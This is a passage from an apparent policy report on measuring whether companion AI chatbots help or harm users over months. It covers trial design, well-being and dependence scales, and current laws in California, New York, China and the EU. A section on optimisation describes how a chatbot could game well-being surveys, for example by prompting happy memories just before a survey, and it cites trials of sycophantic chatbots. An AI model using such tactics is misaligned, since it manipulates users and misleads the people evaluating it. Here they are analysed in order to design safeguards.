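A long trial can harm participants if the product is harmful. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and alert the researchers, monitored their welfare throughout, and at the end gave them information about relationships with AI. Longer studies should also set rules in advance for stopping if one group does much worse. In deactivation experiments, some people may lose their main source of support, so researchers should check on them more often in the first weeks.

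*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking for consent repeatedly during a long study. This makes sense for companion AI because people who agree on the first day may not foresee how attached they will become or how much they will reveal. It also suggests using simulated users to explore conversations that would be too risky for real people. Simulations can help researchers find dangerous replies, but they become less realistic over long periods and cannot show whether real users lose friends.

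A company shouldn't keep a random holdout group on the old version for two years if it has good reason to think the update prevents serious harm. If it can't give everyone the update at once, it can choose the order at random and compare people who have it with people still waiting.

If a trial must exclude people in crisis for their safety, a company could still learn something about them by following those who already use its product, with their consent and with help available if they get worse.

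## Which outcomes should be measured?

In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed personal matters with a chatbot soon found it no more engaging than people who discussed policy did, but they came to rely on it more. Each week the researchers asked whether people wanted to talk through problems with the chatbot between sessions, and whether they had acted on its advice. On a 100-point scale, the personal group scored 7 points higher than the policy group in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth. Personal advice is easier to act on than a discussion of policy, which could explain the gap but less easily its growth. Anyone who measured only enjoyment would have thought that personal conversations were losing their appeal.

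### Ten candidates

The table compares ten outcomes. The last column gives a way for a company to improve the score without making users better off.

| Outcome | What it captures | How fast it responds | Reliability | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary mood | How life feels from hour to hour | Minutes | Poor for one answer, good for an average of many | Ask just after a chat |
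| Life satisfaction | A person's judgement of life as a whole | Months | Moderate | Lower users' hopes |
| WHO-5 | Good mood, calm and energy | Two weeks | Good | Survey only people who stay |
| UCLA loneliness | Feeling short of company | Weeks to months | Good | Encourage users to count the chatbot as company |
| Depression and anxiety screens | Symptoms of illness | Two weeks | Good | Turn away people in distress |
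| Time with other people | Displacement of friends and family | Weeks to months | Poor from memory, better from diaries | Prompt brief, pointless contact |
| Sleep | Displacement of rest | Days | Fair from memory, better from sensors | Count only users who share sensor data |
| Dependence scales | Lost control, distress without the product | Months | Consistent answers, disputed meaning | Present heavy use as normal |
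| Regret | Whether users endorse their own use | Weeks | Little tested | Remind users of what they gained |
| Payment to stop | Value of access plus the pain of quitting | Days | Noisy | Make quitting more painful |

Momentary mood comes closest to Kahneman's experienced utility. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random times to rate how they feel. If someone's mood usually swings by about 2 points around its average, averaging 40 answers reduces the margin of error from about 4 points for a single answer to 0.6. People tire of the prompts, so prompting them for a week every few months is more realistic than prompting them all year.

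Life satisfaction can be measured with one question, but the answers are less stable than one might expect. In 2008, Alan Krueger and David Schkade reported a correlation of only about 0.6 between answers the same women gave two weeks apart, though few of their lives can have changed much in that time.

The WHO-5, a World Health Organization questionnaire, is a good compromise. People say how often they have felt, for example, calm and relaxed in the past two weeks, and researchers convert the five answers to a score from 0 to 100. *The WHO-5 Well-Being Index* (2015), a systematic review, reports translations into more than 30 languages. *Web-Based Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Well-being*, a trial of online courses, treats a change of 10 points as clinically meaningful.

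A WHO-5 score below 50 suggests a need for clinical assessment. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients* reports that the questionnaire detects 93% of people with depression and wrongly flags 17% of those without it. If 100 of 1,000 users are depressed, it would flag 93 of them and 153 others. The WHO-5 is useful for comparing groups, but most people it flags in a general population would not be depressed. Longer screens such as the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety ask about symptoms directly, but they can't replace a diagnosis either.

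When people use companion AI, a low score on a loneliness scale can reflect companionship from a chatbot rather than from other people. The UCLA scale has 20 questions, and *Hikikomori in the Middle East* reports that answers to them are highly consistent with one another (0.89 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect). But one of the questions is how often people feel that they lack companionship. A man who talks to a chatbot every night might answer "never" with the chatbot in mind. His answer is accurate if loneliness is only a feeling, but it doesn't show whether he has any friends. Researchers should therefore also ask how much time people spend with others and how many people they could confide in.

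The breadth of the measure also matters, since the single question and the broader scale in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* produced different results. It seems best to include both a short scale and the single question, and to say in advance which result is the main one.

Regret and the payment people would need to stop using a product are closer to their own verdicts on it. Regret can reveal a self-control problem that mood scores miss, but people can't regret missing out on friends they never met, and some may report regret because they find talking to a chatbot embarrassing. The payment is harder to interpret. In the habit model, Tomas would have asked for more money to give up the app once he was hooked, even though it had left him worse off. Researchers should ask people again after a month's break how much they would need to be paid, because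 a large fall would suggest that much of the first amount reflected habit or fear of quitting.

### When people change how they use the scale

Scale recalibration can look like a real change in how people feel. If W is how well a person really fares, a simple model of the rating R they give is

R = a + b·W

Here a is how high or low the person's ratings tend to be, and b is how widely the person spreads them. Suppose an app raises users' mood by a steady 10 points out of 100, but after two months they have become stricter raters and score everything 5 points lower. The measured benefit falls from 10 points to 5, although the real benefit hasn't changed.

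*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to correct for differences in how people use rating scales. Its survey of 3,358 online respondents included calibration questions, which should have the same true answer for everyone. Some asked how dark differently shaded circles were, and others asked respondents to rate the well-being of invented people described in short vignettes. If one respondent rates the same circles 10 points higher than another does, a difference in their happiness ratings may also come from how they use the scale.

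To check the method, the researchers asked people to rate their own height from 0 to 100 and to give it in feet and inches. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.49 (1 would be a perfect match), but it rose to 0.85 after the researchers adjusted for differences in how people use the scale. They also found that these differences and random errors together made up more than half the variation in well-being scores. An effect reported as 0.10 SD might therefore be about 0.15 SD relative to the real differences in well-being between people.

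Randomization removes pre-existing differences in how people use a rating scale, but the product itself can change how they use it. This could have affected the results of the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people with a sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives. They may have enjoyed their friends less, or they may have enjoyed them as much as before but reserved the top of the scale for someone as attentive as the chatbot.

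Vignettes would not fully settle this. Suppose both groups rated Maria, an invented woman whose friends listen but often change the subject, and the sycophantic group scored her lower. That would show that the group's standards had risen, but higher standards can make people really less happy with their friends. A researcher who adjusted for Maria's score would then remove the harm the trial was meant to detect. Having people rate circles avoids this problem but misses any change specific to judgements of friendship. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that such specific habits account for about two fifths of the differences in scale use. It would also help to know whether people had started turning down invitations.

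People's use of rating scales changes within the length of a typical trial. Benjamin and colleagues found that only about 55% of the variation in how high or low people rate things persisted over seven weeks. If some people become stricter and others more lenient, the changes add noise. Recalibration would look like adaptation only if users' ratings drifted in the same direction, and by more than the comparison group's.

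Some evidence suggests that this is not the main explanation. People who stayed unemployed kept reporting low life satisfaction for years, so people don't automatically adjust their standards to whatever happens to them. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants came to rate the warm models as less engaging but still rated them as equally helpful. A general change in how participants used the rating scales would have shifted both ratings, though they may have become stricter only about how engaging the models were.

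People's memories provide another test. *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, a forum discussion, describes a study in which Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik showed Germans nine pictures of how satisfaction might change over time and asked which fitted their own lives. Their choices closely matched the ratings they had given over the years, as we would expect if they had used the scale the same way throughout. Some may have remembered their earlier answers, though. Recalibration could therefore explain part of a fading benefit, but probably not most of it. Benjamin and colleagues leave a direct test to future research.

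Calibration questions also take up space in a survey. Prati, who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal, a group that publishes evaluations of research, praised it but said it is unclear how well the correction works with only two or three calibration questions. *Scale norming undermines the use of life satisfaction for charity evaluation* suggests a check that takes less space: asking people to re-rate their past from their present perspective. Someone who rated life 7 in January and now says January was a 5 has probably changed standards, or is misremembering.

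### Do dependence scales measure dependence?

Researchers have quickly written many questionnaires for chatbot dependence, mostly by adapting older ones. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and traced scales to questionnaires about social media, smartphones, computers and, in one case, fast food. Most of the studies were single surveys, and more than half recruited university students.

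The widely used Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 items modelled on the criteria for internet gaming disorder. Its developers tested it on 1,040 Taiwanese adults and found that higher scores were associated with more depression. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, counts at least seven instruments, all in the early stages of validation, and notes that no diagnostic manual recognizes a chatbot disorder. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, another review, finds that answers within a scale are usually consistent, but that researchers need more evidence on whether scores predict later problems or reflect changes in a person.

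Agreement between items is easy to achieve and doesn't establish what a scale measures. Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2021) made this point with satire in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*. They reworded popular social media addiction scales to ask about spending time with friends. Scores on the new questionnaire were fairly stable over four weeks and related to personality in plausible ways. Under the usual scoring rules, 69% of respondents qualified as addicted to their friends.

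Chatbot scales can make the same mistake with useful work. Dagnino and colleagues found one that combined difficulty stopping with always preferring ChatGPT for finding information, but that preference may only mean that ChatGPT is good at the task. On a hypothetical scale of ten statements, each rated from 1 to 5, a translator who works with a chatbot all day might give a 5 to four statements about preference, absorption and time spent, and a 1 to the other six, for an average of 2.6. A lonely user would also average 2.6 by giving a 4 to four statements about failing to cut down, distress, lost sleep and neglected friends, and 1s and 2s that add up to 10 to the other six.

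*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) scores reliance on a chatbot for getting things done separately from reliance on it for company. Answers from 386 Spanish users fitted that division. The scores don't measure harm, since a person can rely on a chatbot for company and be better off for it.

The scales may also miss people who are dependent. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25, 74 of whom described themselves as dependent. Their scores on existing scales did not indicate dependence. They used the word to mean constant use and handing over tasks, and they worried about losing their own abilities. Either the scales leave out something important, or young people say "dependent" where a psychologist would say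 "reliant". A questionnaire can't settle which explanation is right, but testing what people can do without the chatbot would help.

In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, a rare study of users over time, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) recorded why 114 adults used AI and surveyed them a year later. People with stronger motives of any kind, including practical ones, went on to report more problematic use, and using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than frequency of use did. That fits the view that hours are a poor measure of dependence. However, the follow-up survey covered both emotional use and problematic use, and the original scale counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety as a sign of a problem, so some of the link may come from asking about similar things twice. Suh and colleagues also left out the items on two of the clearest signs of dependence, irritability without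 access and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in their survey covered them.

Average dependence scores are a poor guide because most people score near the bottom of the scale, and a few could become severely dependent without moving the average much. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged 1.45 for emotional dependence after a week, on a scale from 1 to 5.

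Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that nobody should call chatbot use addictive without convincing evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and impaired functioning. They think research has not yet provided that evidence. An evaluator can apply their criteria without diagnosing anyone, by asking whether people have tried and failed to cut down, feel distressed without the chatbot, or neglect other things because of it. Evaluators should record hours of use separately from these answers.

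### Counting the people who get worse

Studies should report how many people worsen by a meaningful amount as well as the average change. For the WHO-5, a fall of 10 points is a reasonable threshold, and clinicians often use 5 points on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27. Where no such threshold exists, researchers can calculate how large a change has to be before measurement error is an unlikely explanation:

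threshold = 1.96 × SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability))

With a reliability of 0.90 and an SD of 3.1 points, the threshold is 2.7 points. *Predictors and moderators of outcome of ICBT for loneliness*, a study of online therapy, used thresholds of 2.7 to 2.9 points on a loneliness scale from 9 to 36. It based reliability on how well answers agreed within one sitting. That measure does not include the ordinary variation between good and bad weeks, so the thresholds are too low for judging lasting change.

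Many people cross such thresholds for reasons unrelated to the product. Suppose WHO-5 scores have a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.7 between measurements three months apart. Even if the average doesn't change, about 26% of people's scores will fall by 10 points or more. That figure is alarming only if it is higher among users than in a randomized comparison group. If the app lowers the scores of 3% of users by 20 points and doesn't affect the rest, the share who worsen by that much rises from 26% to about 27.4%. Detecting that difference reliably would take nearly 15,000 people in each group, more than most universities can recruit, though a large chatbot company can.

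Results for isolated users can disappear in the same way. If 5% of users are isolated and the app worsens their well-being by 0.3 SD without affecting anyone else, the overall average falls by only 0.015 SD. A trial would need about 70,000 people in each group to detect that drop. A trial that recruited only isolated people would need about 175 in each group to detect the 0.3 SD drop. Researchers should use answers given before the trial to decide who counts as isolated, because the product may change those answers.

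Minors also need separate results, based on questionnaires and thresholds tested on their age group. Vasiliu describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which the share classed as dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24% in one semester. Without a comparison group or an agreed threshold, it is hard to tell whether the rise was a growing problem or the normal spread of a useful tool. Changes in sleep and time with friends would be easier to interpret.

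### One number for everything

Governments often have to compare a loneliness programme with a bus route, which is difficult with ten separate outcomes. In 2021 the UK Treasury published guidance on a common unit, the wellbeing-year or WELLBY. One WELLBY is a change of one point in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year:

WELLBYs = number of people × change in life satisfaction × years

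The Treasury valued a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The £10,000 figure comes from valuing a year in full health at £70,000 and treating it as worth seven points of life satisfaction. The £16,000 figure comes from estimates of how much income raises life satisfaction.

The invented app slightly helps 970 people and seriously harms 30. Its gains come to 48.5 WELLBYs a year (970 × 0.05) and its losses to 45 (30 × 1.5). The net gain is 3.5 WELLBYs, worth £45,500, but this total doesn't show that anyone was harmed.

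The figure also assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale. If the points lost by the 30 are worth 10% more than the points gained by the others, the losses rise to 49.5 and the app does more harm than good. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) tested this kind of assumption by re-estimating over 40,000 results from more than 80 economics papers. Assuming a mildly uneven scale rarely changed whether something appeared good or bad for well-being, but it made comparisons of effect sizes unreliable. A WELLBY total that weighs small gains against large losses depends on those comparisons.

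Sen argued that life satisfaction also misses the losses of someone who has learned to want less. WELLBYs can still be useful, because a council with one budget has to trade outcomes off, and a stated exchange rate is easier to criticize than a hidden one. But an evaluator of companion AI should publish the separate outcomes first, and calculate WELLBYs from them only if someone needs to compare the product with other uses of the money.

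### A minimum set

A small set of questions should be able to detect each path described earlier: fading pleasure, dependence, displacement and growing benefit. It should also cover more than one theory of welfare. The following set would take most people about five minutes.

| Outcome | Questions | Main reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | 5 | Shows whether a benefit to mood lasts |
| Life satisfaction | 1 | Records people's own judgement of their lives |
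| Short loneliness scale | 3 | Tests the main benefit that companions promise |
| Days with friends or family last week; people to confide in | 2 | Detects displacement of people |
| Usual hours of sleep | 1 | Detects displacement of rest |
| Failed attempts to cut down; distress without it; neglected duties | 3 | Detects dependence |
| Depression screen | 8 | Counts people who become seriously worse |

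The depression screen is the PHQ-9 without its question about self-harm. Researchers should ask that question only if someone is ready to respond to the answers. A subgroup could also do a week of experience sampling and say how much they would have to be paid to give up the product.

The evidence best supports the WHO-5, the loneliness scale and the depression screen, because researchers have used them for decades and know roughly what a meaningful change looks like. Time with other people is harder to measure well, but evaluators should include it because the French trial and the experiment by Zhao and colleagues both found effects on contact with others. The dependence questions have the weakest support, but they belong in the set because no other measure covers the same harm. Evaluators should report each answer separately until research shows that a total score predicts later problems.

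Survey questions must keep the same wording throughout a study. Between its two surveys, *Living with AI Companions* changed its question about why people used Character.AI, so it had to measure change using a few keywords that users had chosen to describe their relationship with the chatbot. A language model then sorted those keywords into categories.

### If companies optimize for it

Training a chatbot to raise users' WHO-5 well-being scores six months later would probably serve them better than training it to increase return visits. But any measure becomes less trustworthy once a company profits from raising it. A chatbot could remind people of their happiest moments the day before a survey or, if the survey counted days with family contact, suggest a two-minute call to a cousin. The easiest way to raise the average might be to discourage lonely people from signing up, which would leave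 the remaining users no better off.

Even an honest company can overestimate how much its chatbot improves well-being. Suppose it tests 20 equally good versions on 800 users each and releases the one with the highest well-being score. By chance alone, the winner will on average score about 0.07 SD above the typical version, slightly more than the measured benefit of quitting Facebook. Testing the winner again on new users would remove this bias.

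Preventing deliberate gaming requires other safeguards. An outside researcher could choose whom to survey and when, include people who have stopped using the product, and compare everyone with a randomized group. Keeping a few outcomes out of training and changing them each year would also help. If WHO-5 scores rose while users' friends reported seeing less of them, the company would have raised the scores more than it improved users' lives.

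## What do regulators and AI companies require, and what could they require?

None of the main laws on companion AI requires a company to find out whether its users are better off after several months. Most require warnings, breaks and crisis procedures, and the newest also restrict what a chatbot may say to minors. The table shows these laws as of December 2026.

| Law or inquiry | Main duties or questions | Evidence about users |
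|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, since January 2026 | Crisis procedures, AI notices, break reminders for minors | Yearly count of crisis referrals, from July 2027 |
| California SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | Time limits and limits on replies, for minors | Assessment of risks to minors before release |
| New York Article 47, since November 2025 | Crisis procedures, AI notices | None |
| New York Article 48, from January 2027 | Ban on twelve features for minors | None |
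| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry, since September 2025 | How seven companies test for harm to minors | Whatever the companies already have |
| China's interim measures, since July 2026 | Crisis intervention, limits on excessive use | Signs of distress in individual users |
| EU AI Act | AI notices, ban on harmful manipulation | None on lasting welfare |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risk assessments by the largest platforms and search engines | Yearly assessment that covers mental well-being |

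### California and New York

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. From July 2027, their operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to a crisis service, and describe their procedures for handling talk of suicide. The report must contain "only the information listed", so it cannot cover loneliness, sleep or dependence.

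Even as a measure of crises, the number of referrals is hard to interpret. Suppose 10,000 users of an app mention suicide in a year and its software detects half of them, so the company reports 5,000 referrals. If better software detects 90%, the company reports 9,000, and the app looks more dangerous although it has become safer. Different companies' figures may also not be comparable, because the law requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts but, as the Daily Journal points out, gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

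According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier, stronger version of the law would have required regular independent audits and banned reward systems that encourage addictive use, but the final text includes neither provision.

SB 1119 reintroduced audits. It is known as Adam's Law, after a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the bill. According to the text CalMatters (2026) publishes, an operator must assess the risks to minors, including severe psychological harm, before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. The operator must describe its tests and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify that choice.

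This requires companies to provide evidence, but they could probably do so by testing the chatbot's replies. The law requires operators to test the product with representative samples of children and parents every two years, but only to check that participants can find and use the safety settings.

SB 1119 may also discourage companies from looking hard for risks. An operator must reduce the risks that its own assessment identifies, and it needs an audit before releasing a major change if the assessment shows an increased risk. A company that finds no risks avoids both requirements. The auditor checks whether the company followed the law, not how its users are faring, and the public sees only a summary.

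Operators with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. That probably exempts nearly all dedicated companion apps. At Ark Invest's estimate of $0.03 in revenue per hour of use, an app would need about 46 million people to use it for an hour every day to earn $500 million a year. Autonomy estimates that all English-language companion apps together have about 16 million daily users.

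New York's Article 47 applies to users of all ages. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that operators must tell people they are talking to AI at the start of each interaction and at least every three hours after that. A user who chats for an hour every evening would never see the three-hour reminder.

It is less clear whether Article 47 covers general assistants. The definition in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. Manatt, a law firm, thinks the law still covers chatbots that act as companions. If it doesn't, the law misses the products that most people use for company.

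Article 48 avoids this problem by covering almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the governor signed it on October 28, 2026. New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) bans features including flattery, simulated relationships and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. It also bars chatbots from using personal information that a minor shared more than twelve hours earlier. Operators face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but they don't have to measure whether minors fare better under these rules.

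### The federal inquiry, China and the EU

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement and how they measure and monitor harm before and after release. These are the right questions for judging lasting welfare, but the inquiry focuses on children and teenagers, and the companies can report only what they chose to measure. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the FTC often takes years to publish a report from such an inquiry. The FTC doesn't seem to have published any findings from this one yet.

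China's rules address dependence most directly. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists emotional dependency among the risks that led five government bodies to issue the rules. Xinhua (2026) reports that platforms must detect emotional distress, intervene in crises and limit excessive use. Detecting distress doesn't show a provider whether its product caused it. The rules cover services that simulate a personality and sustain emotional interaction, but Just Security notes that they exempt ordinary question-and-answer tools.

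The EU's AI Act has banned manipulative techniques since February 2025, but only if they distort people's behavior and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority would need evidence of harm to enforce this ban against a companion app, and the Act doesn't require the company to collect that evidence from its users. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI.

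The Digital Services Act comes closer. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their services seriously harm people's physical and mental well-being. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. But companies can choose their own methods and don't have to run a trial.

How far the Act covers chatbots is also uncertain. A service for private conversations with a companion isn't a platform under the Act, because it doesn't spread users' content to the public. The Act is more likely to cover ChatGPT's search feature. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission began considering whether to treat it as a very large search engine.

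The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act on manipulative and addictive design, and in its work programme it scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act will not bind anyone for some time. It could fill a gap by requiring evidence that a design serves users over months, instead of only listing designs to avoid.

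### What companies measure

Companies have published more about what their chatbots say than about how their users are doing. This matters because a chatbot can give a faultless reply to someone who then stays up until three in the morning talking to it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, describes a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance. An automated grader rated 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies as meeting OpenAI's standards, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which is about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time.

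That estimate comes from what people type, so it leaves out anyone who depends on ChatGPT without showing it in a conversation. It could also fall even if dependence doesn't. If a new version responds coolly when users say they prefer it to their friends, they may stop saying so but still prefer it. To find out whether dependence had fallen, OpenAI would have to survey its users.

OpenAI promised to include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for later models, and began doing so with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. These tests examine a model's replies, so they take hours instead of months, and they can stop a company from releasing a chatbot that encourages emotional reliance. But OpenAI's four-week trial with MIT is better evidence about welfare.

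Anthropic has mostly studied conversations. Its *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations were emotional or personal, and that users tended to sound slightly more positive by the end. Anthropic acknowledged that this didn't establish a lasting benefit. In early 2026 it published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations that looked for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs or making decisions for them. Severe cases were rare, but users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that showed these signs.

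Google DeepMind's personalization study followed users for five days, but all of them had a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. Meta's main published experiments on welfare are about Facebook and Instagram. It has relied on restrictions for its AI characters, and in January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to them.

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. If it had removed access in random order over three months, researchers could have compared teenagers who had lost their companions with those who still had them. The best-known evidence on Replika comes from outside the company, in a Stanford survey of 1,006 student users published in 2024. In that survey, 3% said the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. That would be a major benefit if true, but the survey had no comparison group and reached only people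 who were using the app.

### Four ways to get better evidence or reduce harm

A regulator could require trials before release, monitoring after release, access for independent researchers, or limits on design. Their practical costs differ a lot.

| | Trials before release | Monitoring after release | Researcher access and holdouts | Design limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High | Low to moderate | Moderate | Low |
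| Delay to updates | Months | None | None for most users | Little |
| Privacy risk | Low | Moderate | High if researchers read chats | Low, apart from age checks |
| Burden on small firms | Heavy | Moderate | Heavy | Light |
| How a company could avoid finding harm | Run a small or short trial | Survey only people who stay | Withhold data | Measure nothing |

Trials before release give the clearest evidence of a new product's effects. Suppose a regulator wants a company to show that its companion doesn't lower well-being by more than 0.1 SD over three months. If the product really has no effect, the company needs about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of meeting that standard, or roughly 3,900 recruits in total if a fifth drop out. At $100 per recruit, the trial costs $390,000. Adjusting for people's starting scores could halve the cost, but even $195,000 could bankrupt a start-up.

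They are also too slow for updates that come every few months. It seems best to require them only for new companion products and for major changes to voice, memory or personality. For smaller updates, the company could give the new version to a random half of users first and survey both halves before releasing it to everyone.

But small changes can add up. If ten updates each lower well-being by 0.02 SD, no realistic trial would detect any one of them, yet together they lower it by 0.2 SD. A holdout group that kept the version from before the updates would reveal their total effect, provided that version was still safe to use.

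Monitoring after release covers the people who chose the product, and it costs little more than a survey. But if users' average WHO-5 score falls by 3 points between September and January, monitoring without a comparison group can't show whether the chatbot or the winter caused the drop. Monitoring is therefore most useful for spotting problems that a randomized comparison can then check.

Independent researchers have less reason than a company to want a particular answer. They can stay independent even when the company takes part, as in the 2020 Facebook experiment. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of SB 1119 mentions a process for qualified researchers, but the final text has none. Researchers couldn't tell from usage logs alone what caused any harm, so they also need the power to have a company assign versions to users at random.

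To estimate an effect, researchers need to know which version each person got, how long the person used it, and how the person answered the surveys. They don't usually need to read anyone's conversations. The company could keep the usage records and an outside body could keep the survey answers, with a random code linking the two. Answers about depression would still be sensitive, so people should be able to refuse without losing access to the product.

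Design limits are the quickest option, and small firms can follow them without hiring a statistician, but lawmakers have to guess which features do harm. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns of a patchwork of laws that burdens companies without protecting children. Ambrose, who writes for a technology policy think tank, prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

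By that standard, some of the new limits look better supported than others. A ban on clingy replies to people saying goodbye has good support, because the "one more thing" hook kept people talking without making them expect to enjoy the conversation more. Limits on flattery have some support from the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which a sycophantic chatbot left people less satisfied with their social lives than a neutral one did.

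The case for restricting memory is weaker. Kirk and colleagues found that memory didn't make a chatbot more engaging, and in the Google DeepMind study, closeness grew at about the same rate with or without it. SB 1119's default limits of one hour a session and two hours a day may protect some minors' sleep, but they wouldn't prevent attachment, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial became sadder at parting after chats of five to ten minutes a day. But all these studies tested adults, and minors may react differently.

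Limits can also remove useful features. Flourish, the app with the clearest benefits in a trial, has a chatbot that asks students how they feel and then suggests an activity. New York's ban on unprompted emotional questions could make it unlawful to offer that design to a 17-year-old. If a chatbot can't use what a minor told it the day before, it can't ask how a difficult conversation with a parent went. Lawmakers could allow exceptions for products that have shown a benefit in a good trial, which would give companies a reason to run one.

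### What a tiered rule might demand

A rule that demanded the same evidence from everyone would either crush small companies or ask too little of large ones. Revenue is a poor way to separate them, because an app with little revenue can have millions of users. It makes more sense to count companion users:

companion users = monthly users × share who use the product for company or emotional support

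The share is close to 1 for a dedicated companion app. A regulator could estimate it for a general assistant with a representative survey. The tiers in the table below are illustrative, and each includes the duties of the tiers above it.

| Monthly companion users | Added duties |
|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | Crisis procedures, basic design limits, tests of replies |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Surveys twice a year of a random sample, including people who have left |
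| 1 million to 10 million | A three-month randomized trial each year, and one before any major change |
| Over 10 million | A year-long holdout, access for independent researchers, separate results for isolated users and a count of people who get much worse |

The surveys would use the short set of outcomes described earlier. A product open to minors could move up a tier, with separate results for minors and with parents' consent. The lowest threshold has a precedent in the draft of China's measures, which required a security assessment once a service had more than 100,000 monthly users or a million registered ones, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*.

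An app with 300,000 users, all using it for companionship, would have to run surveys but not its own trial. A general assistant with 50 million users, 4% of whom use it for companionship, would have 2 million companion users and would need a yearly trial. The definition of companion use matters a great deal for the largest products. A product with 800 million users would have 32 million companion users at a 4% share, but only 1.2 million at OpenAI's 0.15%, which would keep the company out of the most demanding tier. Companies therefore shouldn't be allowed to choose the measure that determines their duties.

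Many small apps could together do a lot of harm. A hundred apps with 80,000 users each would have 8 million users in total, and no survey would cover any of them. A regulator could collect a small fee from each app to fund a shared trial that randomly assigned volunteers to one of several apps or to none. The trial would show whether such apps are harmful on average, but it would be too small to judge each one.

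### When a company would rather find nothing

A company that must report harm has an incentive to run a trial too small to find it. If a product lowers well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial with 100 people in each group has only about a 29% chance of detecting the effect, so the company could probably report that it found no significant harm.

Regulators can remove this advantage by making companies rule out harm above a set size. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.28 SD, so a company could almost never rule out a loss of 0.1 SD and would need a larger trial to pass. A company could still run several trials and publish only the best one, so it should register each trial in advance and publish every result.

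Legal risk also discourages companies from studying whether their products harm users. Plaintiffs suing Meta have used its Mercury study as evidence, and other companies' lawyers might conclude that it is safer never to run such a study. If the law required every large company to measure the same outcomes, none could protect itself by staying ignorant. Regulators could also reduce penalties for companies that report harm promptly and fix it, while keeping full penalties for those that hide what they find.
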